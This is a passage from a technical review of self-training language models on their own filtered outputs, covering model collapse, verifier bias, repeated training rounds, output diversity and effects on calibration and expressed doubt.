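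In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues sampled programs at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 to 48.1%. However, they still used truncation at test time, so the experiment did not remove token filtering entirely. The 48.1% is also the best result from 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, although 62 of the 100 beat the original model.

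The lock-and-fork account doesn't fully explain this result. According to the paper's analysis, a model that learned perfectly from untruncated samples would behave like the original model at a different temperature. But the original scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature tested. Choosing the best of 100 results may account for part of the gap, and imperfect learning for some of the rest.

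### How far the unchecked result extends

Zhang and colleagues trained each model for one round, on programming problems only. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on other tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. Smaller models were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of writing shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME 2024, often because it wrote a program instead of giving a number.

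Correctness filters can still help despite this result, even for programming. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training on incorrect programs with valid syntax left pass@1 unchanged, while training on correct ones raised it by about five points. Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered answers lowered the programming scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whereas Zhang and colleagues improved a later model of the same size by 7.5 points. The sampling settings may explain much of this disagreement. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, which reshape the model's probabilities much less than Zhang and colleagues' temperature of 1.6 and threshold of 0.8.

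## Repeated rounds of training on generated data

Developers often run the sample-check-train loop several times, using each round's model to generate the next round's answers. Each new model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, so omissions and errors can build up and lead to model collapse.

### How sampling alone removes variety

The simplest example uses a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too low on average, by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

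$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, it shrinks by 1% a round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. The median variance still shrinks by about 1% a round, compared with about 2% without the correction, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

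The mean also drifts, because each fit keeps the previous sampling error and adds its own. After 100 rounds, it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the true value. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a random walk. It cites a proof that, with unbiased estimates and only generated data, the number of samples must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent collapse.

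A model's answers to a question can lose rare approaches in a similar way. Suppose the model uses an approach in 1% of its answers. The probability that a sample of 100 answers contains no example of it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If this happens and the next model reproduces its training sample exactly, no later sample can contain the approach.

The chance that two random answers use different approaches also falls by 1% a round on average. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows more generally that repeated replacement reduces expected diversity whenever the sample is finite. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state that a single outcome eventually has all the probability. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the 1% approach would take over in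 one run out of a hundred and vanish in the others.

Real language models are less brittle because they give every token some probability and can apply an approach learned from one question to another. But SFT tends to make an approach less likely if the training answers never use it, so the next round is less likely to sample it.

Rare solutions to hard questions are the first at risk because rejection sampling accepts so few answers to those questions. If an approach appears in a tenth of a question's correct answers and a developer draws 40 samples, the accepted answers will lack that approach about 2% of the time at a 90% pass rate, but 92% of the time at a 2% pass rate. A DART-Math quota of 40 correct answers per question reduces the risk to about 1.5% at either pass rate. Increasing the loss weight on the question can't restore a missing approach.

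### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained successive generations of Gaussian mixtures, variational autoencoders (VAEs, neural networks that can generate images) and the language model OPT, each generation on the output of the one before. Rare events disappeared, and later generations drifted away from the original data.

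Xie and Hu list three sources of error behind this drift. A finite sample misses rare events, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. The worked examples above contain only sampling error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on replacing the old data with new output. If a developer adds the new output to the old data instead, the original examples stay in the training set. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), they found that in linear regression, test error grows linearly with the number of rounds when the data is replaced but stays below a fixed limit when it accumulates.

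In the Gaussian example with equal batches, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the accumulated data, so its sampling error moves the mean by $1/k$ as much as it would alone. Over any number of rounds, the squared errors add up to at most $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6\approx 1.64$ times the squared error of the first fit.

| After 100 rounds of 100 samples | Replacing | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|
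| Expected variance, as a share of the original | 37% | 98% |
| Typical error in the mean, in original standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Accumulating generated data limits the damage but can't repair it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of samples per round, the error eventually rises towards a finite limit.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any lasting rise above the starting error, so it covers accumulation without new real data. Researchers who reserve the term for errors that grow without limit would say that accumulation prevents collapse. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have also argued in later analyses that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions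 and may be lower in realistic training.

By late 2026, theorists were asking how much fresh real data is enough. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study accumulation when the model can't tell real data from generated data. Let $f_t$ be the expected number of fresh real examples added in round $t$, and $M_t$ the size of the whole dataset after that round. The fitted Gaussian converges to the true one exactly when

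$$\frac{f_1}{M_1}+\frac{f_2}{M_2}+\frac{f_3}{M_3}+\dots=\infty$$

Each term is the share of the dataset made up of fresh real data from that round. Any fixed share of real data above zero in each batch satisfies the condition. With equal batches, each term is close to the batch's real share divided by $t$, so a real share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ is enough, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is not.

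Convergence can still be extremely slow when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the mean converges at the same rate as with only real data. At 90%, the model implies that the squared error falls roughly as $t^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. In this model, fresh data eventually corrects any early damage, whereas Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible.

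### What a verifier adds

In most rejection-sampling loops, the new information comes from the verifier rather than from fresh human answers. Yi and colleagues analysed this case in October 2025 using linear regression, where an output $y$ equals $x^\top\theta^\star$ plus random noise and the task is to estimate $\theta^\star$:

1. Estimate $\theta^\star$ from a set of real data.
2. Generate new outputs from the estimate, with noise added.
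3. Keep a pair $(x,y)$ only if $|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c$.
4. Fit the next estimate to the accepted pairs alone, and repeat from step 2.

The vector $\theta_c$ represents what the verifier treats as true, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Yi and colleagues assume that $\theta^\star$ lies within $r$ of $\theta_c$, that the verifier returns only yes or no, and that the inputs point in a fixed set of perpendicular directions, with the same number of accepted samples in each.

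After one round, the expected squared error has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{synthetic variance}}_{\text{falls as }1/n_1}+\underbrace{\text{verification variance}}_{\text{what remains of the original sampling error}}+\underbrace{\text{verification bias}}_{\text{zero if }\theta_c=\theta^\star}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of accepted samples in each direction. Filtering discards outputs far from $\theta_c$, which shrinks the sampling error from the small real dataset. But it pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$, which adds bias if the verifier is wrong. The round improves the model if it removes more variance than it adds in bias and new sampling noise.

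A one-dimensional example shows what happens next. Suppose the true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts outputs between −0.8 and 1.2, so its center is 0.2. With unlimited samples, each new estimate is the average of the accepted outputs:

| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
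| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The same verifier cuts the weaker model's error by more than half but doubles the better model's error. Widening the accepted range to two standard deviations either side of the center changes only how fast the models approach the center. Near the center, each round removes about 23% of the remaining distance with the wider range, compared with 71% with the stricter verifier.

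Yi and colleagues prove the general version. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds, and let $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k$ be the numbers of accepted samples per direction, counting back from the latest round. With $p$ parameters, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and some constant $\rho<1$,

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{m_1}+\frac{\rho^3}{m_2}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{m_k}\right)$$

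The influence of the starting estimate shrinks geometrically, and the noise term vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to $\theta_c$, regardless of the real data. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the true value. With a slightly biased verifier, the model improves at first, but the gains then level off or partly reverse. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse than it was at the start.

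One experiment tested this on a VAE that began with 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a second network, the verifier, scored generated images for realism, and the VAE retrained on the best 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, its best score on Fréchet inception distance, an image-quality measure where lower is better, was 21.2. A VAE trained directly on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. But the best verifier had also been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections gave the VAE information that was missing from its original 500. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the VAE stopped improving early or got worse.

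### When a stricter check makes things worse

In October 2026, Sheen and Zhou gave a more detailed regression analysis in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Their verifier has no bias and accepts any output within $\delta$ of the true value. They also vary the amount of random noise in the generated outputs, $\tilde\sigma$, and compare it to a language model's sampling temperature.

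When training updates every parameter, it multiplies the error inherited from the original model by about $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, provided that $\delta$ is smaller than the noise $\tilde\sigma$ and enough samples pass. Halving $\delta$ then reduces the remaining inherited error to about a sixteenth. If the noise is smaller than $\delta$, the inherited error stays roughly the same.

The noise helps because it varies the outputs the verifier selects from. When the outputs vary widely, the noise happens to cancel the model's error in many of the accepted ones, and training on these corrects the model. If the outputs barely vary, a strict verifier accepts mainly those for inputs on which the model was already accurate, so training corrects little. Too much noise raises the error again, partly because fewer outputs pass.

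At a very low temperature, a language model gives nearly the same answer each time, so rejection sampling mostly keeps answers to questions the model can already solve.

Many developers use partial fine-tuning, which saves memory by updating only some of a model's parameters. In Sheen and Zhou's version, the frozen parameters keep their errors, which also affect which outputs the verifier accepts. If the noise is larger than the original model's error, making the verifier stricter first lowers the overall error and then raises it, because the verifier accepts fewer samples while the frozen errors remain. This U-shaped pattern doesn't appear with full fine-tuning. Over repeated rounds of full fine-tuning with a strict enough verifier, the contribution of the initial error shrinks geometrically.

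### Several rounds with language models

Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that they had trained to summarise news articles. Each round kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. With this filter, the model's score rose and then levelled off. Without it, the score fluctuated around its starting value and did not collapse. However, the model always chose the most probable next token, which removes the sampling noise that drives collapse in the Gaussian example.

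In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, collapse did appear. Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, with these test scores:

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
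| Answer key | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Answer key and reasoning checks | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

Filtering with the answer key prevented the decline seen without a filter, but the score stopped rising after three rounds. Adding the reasoning checks kept it rising, as Yi and colleagues' theory would predict for a less biased verifier. On MATH-500, which the training didn't use, five rounds lowered the score from 45.5% to 41.4% without a filter and raised it to 51.2% with the reasoning checks.

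Two details weaken the comparison. In the first round, the unfiltered model trained on 7,473 solutions and the answer-key model on 46,836. The starting score of 80.5% is also low for this model, probably because a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off many of its answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish sooner.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained code models on programs the models had written, using 5,000 per round. Every type of filter they tried left the models below their starting scores. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiled, kept the output executable and sometimes slowed the decline. Filters based on the model's own judgement weakened as the model got worse. In the clearest case, the model accepted its programs more readily while fewer of them were correct. Even the fixed checks were weak verifiers, because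 a program can compile without solving the problem.

A verifier that makes biased selections can also accelerate collapse, according to research summarised in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026).

### Pass@k and variety over several rounds

Repeated SFT with an answer key usually raises pass@1 for a few rounds and then stops helping. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) sampled 50 answers per question in each round and trained on the correct ones. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks in maths, programming and common sense. Gains levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B rose from 41.6% to 53.9% at its best round, but LLaMA-3-8B rose only from 66.4% to 69.1%. As pass@1 rose, solutions became less varied and performance on out-of-distribution questions fell.

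Pass@k can fall at large $k$ even while pass@1 rises. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for Qwen1.5-7B when it checked its own answers to GSM8K questions over several rounds. The researchers suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and so filtered them out. For models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the benefit of self-checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. When the researchers used correct labels instead of the model's judgement, there was no comparable loss of variety as measured by pass@k.

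Wu, Li and Liu's results don't necessarily contradict this, because a model's answers can lose variety without lowering its pass@k. If two models have equal pass rates on a question, they have the same pass@k, even if one solves it in ten different ways and the other always uses the same method.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct three times with each method. In every run, fine-tuning increased the variety of the output and GRPO reduced it. The difference remained among correct solutions, where the share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.51 after fine-tuning and 0.44 after GRPO. But pass@8 on GSM8K was about 91% for both.

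This result shows that training on checked answers doesn't always narrow a model's output, possibly because the shortest of eight answers is often unusual for the model, so training on it spreads probability to less likely text. But the extra variety didn't make the model better. Its pass@1 on GSM8K was 57.1%, compared with 63.4% after GRPO and slightly more than 59% before training. On hard MATH problems, it scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at $k$ up to 4. Rath and colleagues studied a single training run per model, not repeated rounds.

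### From regression to checked reasoning

The regression models have no answer key and no hard questions, so their results apply only partly to reasoning. An answer key adds outside information every round, whereas in the Gaussian example all information comes from the first sample. With unlimited samples and perfect learning, filtering answers with the key would remove the wrong ones and leave the proportions among correct approaches unchanged, so any loss of variety among correct approaches comes from limited samples and imperfect learning.

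The sample size that matters most is the number of accepted answers per question. If a developer keeps ten, the expected diversity of approaches to that question falls by about 10% each round in the simple resampling model. If the developer keeps only one, the training set contains only one approach to that question, although the model being trained may still learn others from similar questions.

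Sampling noise probably can't explain every plateau. Gains often stop after two to five rounds, but with 100 accepted answers per question, sampling noise would remove only a few percent of the diversity over a few rounds. In such cases, a more likely cause is that training runs out of newly solvable questions, as it did for Zelikman and colleagues.

Yi and colleagues' theorem suggests that repeated training moves a model towards whatever its verifier accepts. When the verifier is an answer key, the model's reasoning, style and expressed confidence can therefore drift from round to round without affecting which answers pass. The argument is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes a single correct set of parameters, and a question can have many good solutions.

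Yi and colleagues' theory less easily accounts for difficulty. It assumes equal numbers of accepted samples in every direction, which resembles DART-Math's equal quotas more than ordinary rejection sampling. In the VAE experiment, they also selected images separately for each digit, because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. Even then, the verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the forms that were harder to generate, and they give this as one reason the improvement stopped. When a question has no accepted answer, more rounds of rejection sampling help with it only if the model learns enough from other questions to start solving it.

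## Effects on calibration and on the expression of doubt

Yeom and colleagues argue that filtering out wrong answers harms a model's calibration. A model trained only on correct solutions learns what correct reasoning looks like, but training never exposes it to its own failures or to the boundary between the two. They expect such a model to become highly confident even in flawed solutions, because it gets no signal about when to be unsure.

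The SFT loss has no term for the model's judgement of its answers, so it does nothing to keep confidence matched to accuracy. This explains why confidence could drift, which is the first half of the argument, but not why it would drift upward.

### Three rounds on MATH

Yeom and colleagues tested the argument by running three rounds of STaR on MATH, using the model's yes/no judgement of each solution to measure its confidence. STaR, developed by Zelikman and colleagues, repeatedly samples answers from a model and trains on the correct ones.

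| Model | Accuracy: base | STaR | ECE: base | STaR | AUROC: base | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.525 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.544 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.408 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.676 | 0.765 |
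| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.727 | 0.710 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply on only one of the six models, Qwen3-4B. It barely moved on the Llama models and fell slightly on Qwen3-8B. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose on four models, and it rose most on Qwen3-4B, the model whose ECE worsened most. These results only partly support the paper's claim that such training consistently harms calibration.

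The Llama results are weak evidence either way, because three rounds of STaR hardly changed those models' accuracy. The models solved 3% to 13% of the questions, so they produced few correct answers to learn from.

On GSM8K, which the training didn't use, Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The base model got 85% of these easier questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.15 of its ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain the results on both GSM8K and MATH. It would bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on GSM8K, where it had been too low, but make the model overconfident on MATH, where its confidence had been roughly right.

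The clearest support for a loss of ranking ability comes from programming. When Yeom and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP, STaR lowered AUROC from 0.551 to 0.523 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.622 to 0.577 on Qwen3-8B. The test set had only about 250 problems, so chance could explain differences of this size.

### Training a model to mark its own answers

Yeom and colleagues' remedy, EPICAR, also uses the discarded answers. A correct solution enters the training set twice, once as a solution to imitate and once as an example that the model should learn to mark "yes" when assessing its own work. A wrong solution enters only as an example to mark "no". The model is then trained on solving and self-assessment together, using ordinary SFT. During sampling, the program also completes badly formatted answers, so that a correct solution isn't labeled "no" because of a missing bracket.

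| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Change in ECE from base | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 0.871 | +0.030 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 8.6% | 0.108 | −0.268 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.4% | 0.415 | −0.081 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% | 0.297 | +0.196 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5% | 0.137 | +0.044 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8% | 0.131 | −0.065 | 0.797 |

EPICAR gave a higher AUROC than both the base model and STaR in all six cases, and higher accuracy than STaR in five. It improved ECE over the base model in only three.

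The largest of those improvements, on Llama-3-3B, is less impressive than it looks because a model with 8.6% accuracy can get a low ECE just by answering "no" most of the time. If it reported 8.6% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would be 0.078, better than the 0.097 it achieved after training. The model's AUROC also stayed close to chance.

The method failed on the smallest model, Llama-3-1B, whose ECE of 0.871 implies an average confidence of at least 84% in answers that were almost always wrong. Yeom and colleagues attribute the failure to the shortage of correct solutions, but that can't be the full explanation. Most of the model's sampled solutions would have been labeled "no", and a model that learned only to answer "no" would have had an ECE of about 0.03.

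On Qwen3-1.7B, the problem was mainly the scale of the confidences. ECE nearly tripled, but AUROC rose from 0.408 to 0.637. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores used to compute the confidences by one fitted number, then reduced ECE to 0.079.

The confidences also transferred poorly to easier questions. On GSM8K, EPICAR raised ECE from 0.445 to 0.671 on Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.215 to 0.364 on Qwen3-8B. These models got 79% and 89% of the questions right, so most of the error must be underconfidence. They may have learned confidences that suit MATH, where about half of their solutions fail, but are too low for GSM8K, where far fewer do.

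Confidence scores that better rank correct answers above incorrect ones are useful even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. Yeom and colleagues sampled several solutions to each MATH-500 question and chose the final answer by a vote that gave more weight to confident solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with EPICAR did as well with 10 samples as the version trained with STaR did with 30.

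### Overconfidence without a filter

A model can become overconfident even when its training set includes its wrong answers. In an experiment reported in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy changed little, from 57.3% to 56.7%, as did AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704.

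The original model was far too confident, with an average confidence of 96%, so the researchers fitted a temperature to correct this and then kept that temperature fixed. With this correction, the model was 4.9 percentage points overconfident after five rounds of training. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers also fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to raise its confidence. If the answers are exact samples from the model, the expected gradient is zero:

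$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. Training on each sampled answer raises its probability, but on average these changes cancel.

The experiment broke this condition in two ways. Each answer went through training twice, which pulled the model towards that particular answer. The researchers also sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.95, which left only the most probable token at 73% of positions. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds, mostly because of the repetition. With one pass through exact samples, entropy stayed flat, though the researchers tested this in only one run.

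A correctness filter changes the calculation. Multiplying each term by $r(y)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y r(y)\,p_\theta(y)$$

which is the gradient of the pass rate. The first step of filtered training therefore raises the pass rate on average, and any effect on self-assessment is a side effect. Many filtered loops also train for several epochs on truncated samples, so some of the overconfidence that researchers attribute to the missing failures may come from repetition and truncation.

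Several changes to the loop prevented the overconfidence, but some overcorrected. The table compares the results after five rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +4.9 |
| One pass per round | 0.727 | −1.7 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −6.9 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −13.2 |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 0.720 | −19.0 |

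The underconfidence is easy to correct without labelled answers by choosing a new temperature that restores the average entropy of the model's predictions to its starting level. This cut the focal-loss model's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094 and kept its advantage in AUROC. Filtering answers by the model's own confidence is a risky substitute for checking them against an answer key. In a single run, training on only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it almost calibrated.

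*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning also makes models overconfident, across different datasets. Such tuning often uses answers written by people or by other models. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of each training token slightly below 100%, reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy. A rise in ECE after self-training may therefore be a general effect of SFT. Comparing the trained model with its base model can't rule this out. A better control would be the same base model trained on the same number of answers from another source.

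Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied self-improvement more broadly, and their results on training are mixed. In most of their experiments, they only prompted a model to criticise and revise its answers, without updating its parameters. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds and that the models' high-confidence answers became less accurate.

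They also fine-tuned two models on a self-correction dataset from an earlier study. Llama-2-7B improved in both accuracy and ECE, while a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse in both. They suspect that the data didn't suit the stronger model's way of reasoning. The paper's abstract recommends recalibrating after every round of self-improvement, but in the results, recalibrating once after the last round gave the lowest ECE. That result is easier to explain than the recommendation, because further self-improvement can undo an earlier correction.

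### Confidence in one's own answers

Part of a model's measured confidence comes from being asked about its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six instruction-tuned models a multiple-choice question and one of its options, placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. They did this for all four options, so the option in the model's turn was not necessarily the one it would have chosen.

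Confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's own answer. The average difference was 15.8 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", and 26.8 points when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". When the answer was presented as the user's, ECE based on the probability of "true" fell by an average of 0.098 without any retraining. Yeom and colleagues also asked models about solutions the models had just written, so the same bias may have raised the confidences they measured.

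Calibration also depends on which confidence score is used. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, cite evidence that the probability a model assigns to "true" when judging an answer is better calibrated than the confidence it states in words. They used this probability as a training signal at test time, which cut ECE by 56% to 78% on four small models. Self-training improved calibration here because the model trained on its judgements of answers as well as on answers.

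SFT can improve one confidence score and damage another. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) rates such scores by how well they identify which answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a reading-comprehension test, fine-tuning raised the rating of average token probability from 0.06 to 0.35 and lowered another score's rating from 0.09 to −0.24. On GSM8K, every score's rating stayed close to zero. A finding that training harms calibration may therefore hold only for the score the researchers used.

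### Correct answers written without doubt

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait", "maybe" or "hmm" before they recheck a step. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training removes these words.

The first experiment varied how much help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got by changing the information in the prompt. The model answered 100 maths problems on which its pass rate was between 12.5% and 50%, and the experiment counted how many times it used any of ten words that often signal doubt.

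| In the prompt | Share correct | Average length, tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of doubt words dropped mostly because the answers got shorter. The answers in the last row are a seventh as long as those in the first and have a twentieth as many doubt words, so the rate fell by about two-thirds, from 14 to 4.7 per 1,000 tokens.

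Kim and colleagues then built two training sets of 800 correct answers each. The model wrote one set from the problems alone and the other with full solutions in view. The training prompts for both contained only the problem. These are the scores of the same model after ordinary SFT:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
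| Written from the problem alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so both sets would have passed a check against an answer key. Training on the second set taught the model to proceed as if it already had the solution, which it doesn't have at test time. The hints in STaR probably gave away less, because they contained only the final answer.

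The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt, because the answers also differ in length, at about 12,000 tokens in one set and 2,000 in the other. Training on short answers could make the model reason less on hard problems, whatever words it uses. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly by penalising the ten words during training with GRPO. They gave each word an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation.

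This intervention is good evidence that suppressing such words does harm, but it too changed the length of the answers. The list also includes "check" and "alternatively", which often introduce new work, so penalising them may discourage that work as well as the expression of doubt.

In the companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to reason without expressing doubt, this time without showing them a solution. They then trained each model on 800 of the correct answers it gave. All five got worse on AIME 2024. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (from 24 of the 30 problems to 13), and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%.

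Adding doubt can also help. The same researchers cut off failed answers partway through, inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, fewer did, and almost none did when the cut came near the end. The researchers used only failed attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how often the phrase would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

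These findings complicate the earlier results on hard examples, because some of the benefit attributed to difficulty may come from the style of reasoning in the answers. Hard problems tend to have long answers with many words like "wait", so selecting hard problems also selects that style. The training answers in a later version of LIMO use "wait" 77 times each on average. Training on 800 of them raised the AIME 2024 scores of some Qwen models by up to 2.6 times but lowered those of several other models.

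Expressing less doubt isn't always harmful, and doubt seems to be least useful on familiar, repetitive tasks. An earlier study found that self-distillation gave shorter answers and higher accuracy than GRPO on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem. Kim and colleagues varied the number of maths questions used to train Qwen3-8B. With up to 128 questions, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter, but its scores on new problems fell, especially with the smallest training sets.

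None of these experiments measured calibration. A model can write "wait" many times and still give its final answer 99% confidence, so doubt words don't show whether its probabilities are accurate. Expressed doubt is also a poor guide to errors. When four reasoning models questioned a step without having found a specific mistake, their reasoning was wrong only about 24% of the time. Such doubts may still be useful, because rechecking a correct step takes little work and catching a hidden mistake can correct the final answer.

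Kim and colleagues measured entropy, which comes closer to internal confidence. On-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt guides the model's own answers, lowered average next-token entropy from 0.378 to 0.248. AIME 2024 accuracy fell by about 40% in the same experiment. The drop in both suggests overconfidence, but token entropy also reflects how many ways there are to phrase a sentence. Comparing the model's confidence in its final answers with its accuracy would show whether it was overconfident.

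### Training on facts the model doesn't know

A factual question that a model always gets wrong has a fail rate of 100%, so difficulty weighting would give it the most emphasis. Reasoning rarely helps with such a question, because the model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. Training on the answer might therefore teach the model to guess confidently when it hasn't learned a fact.

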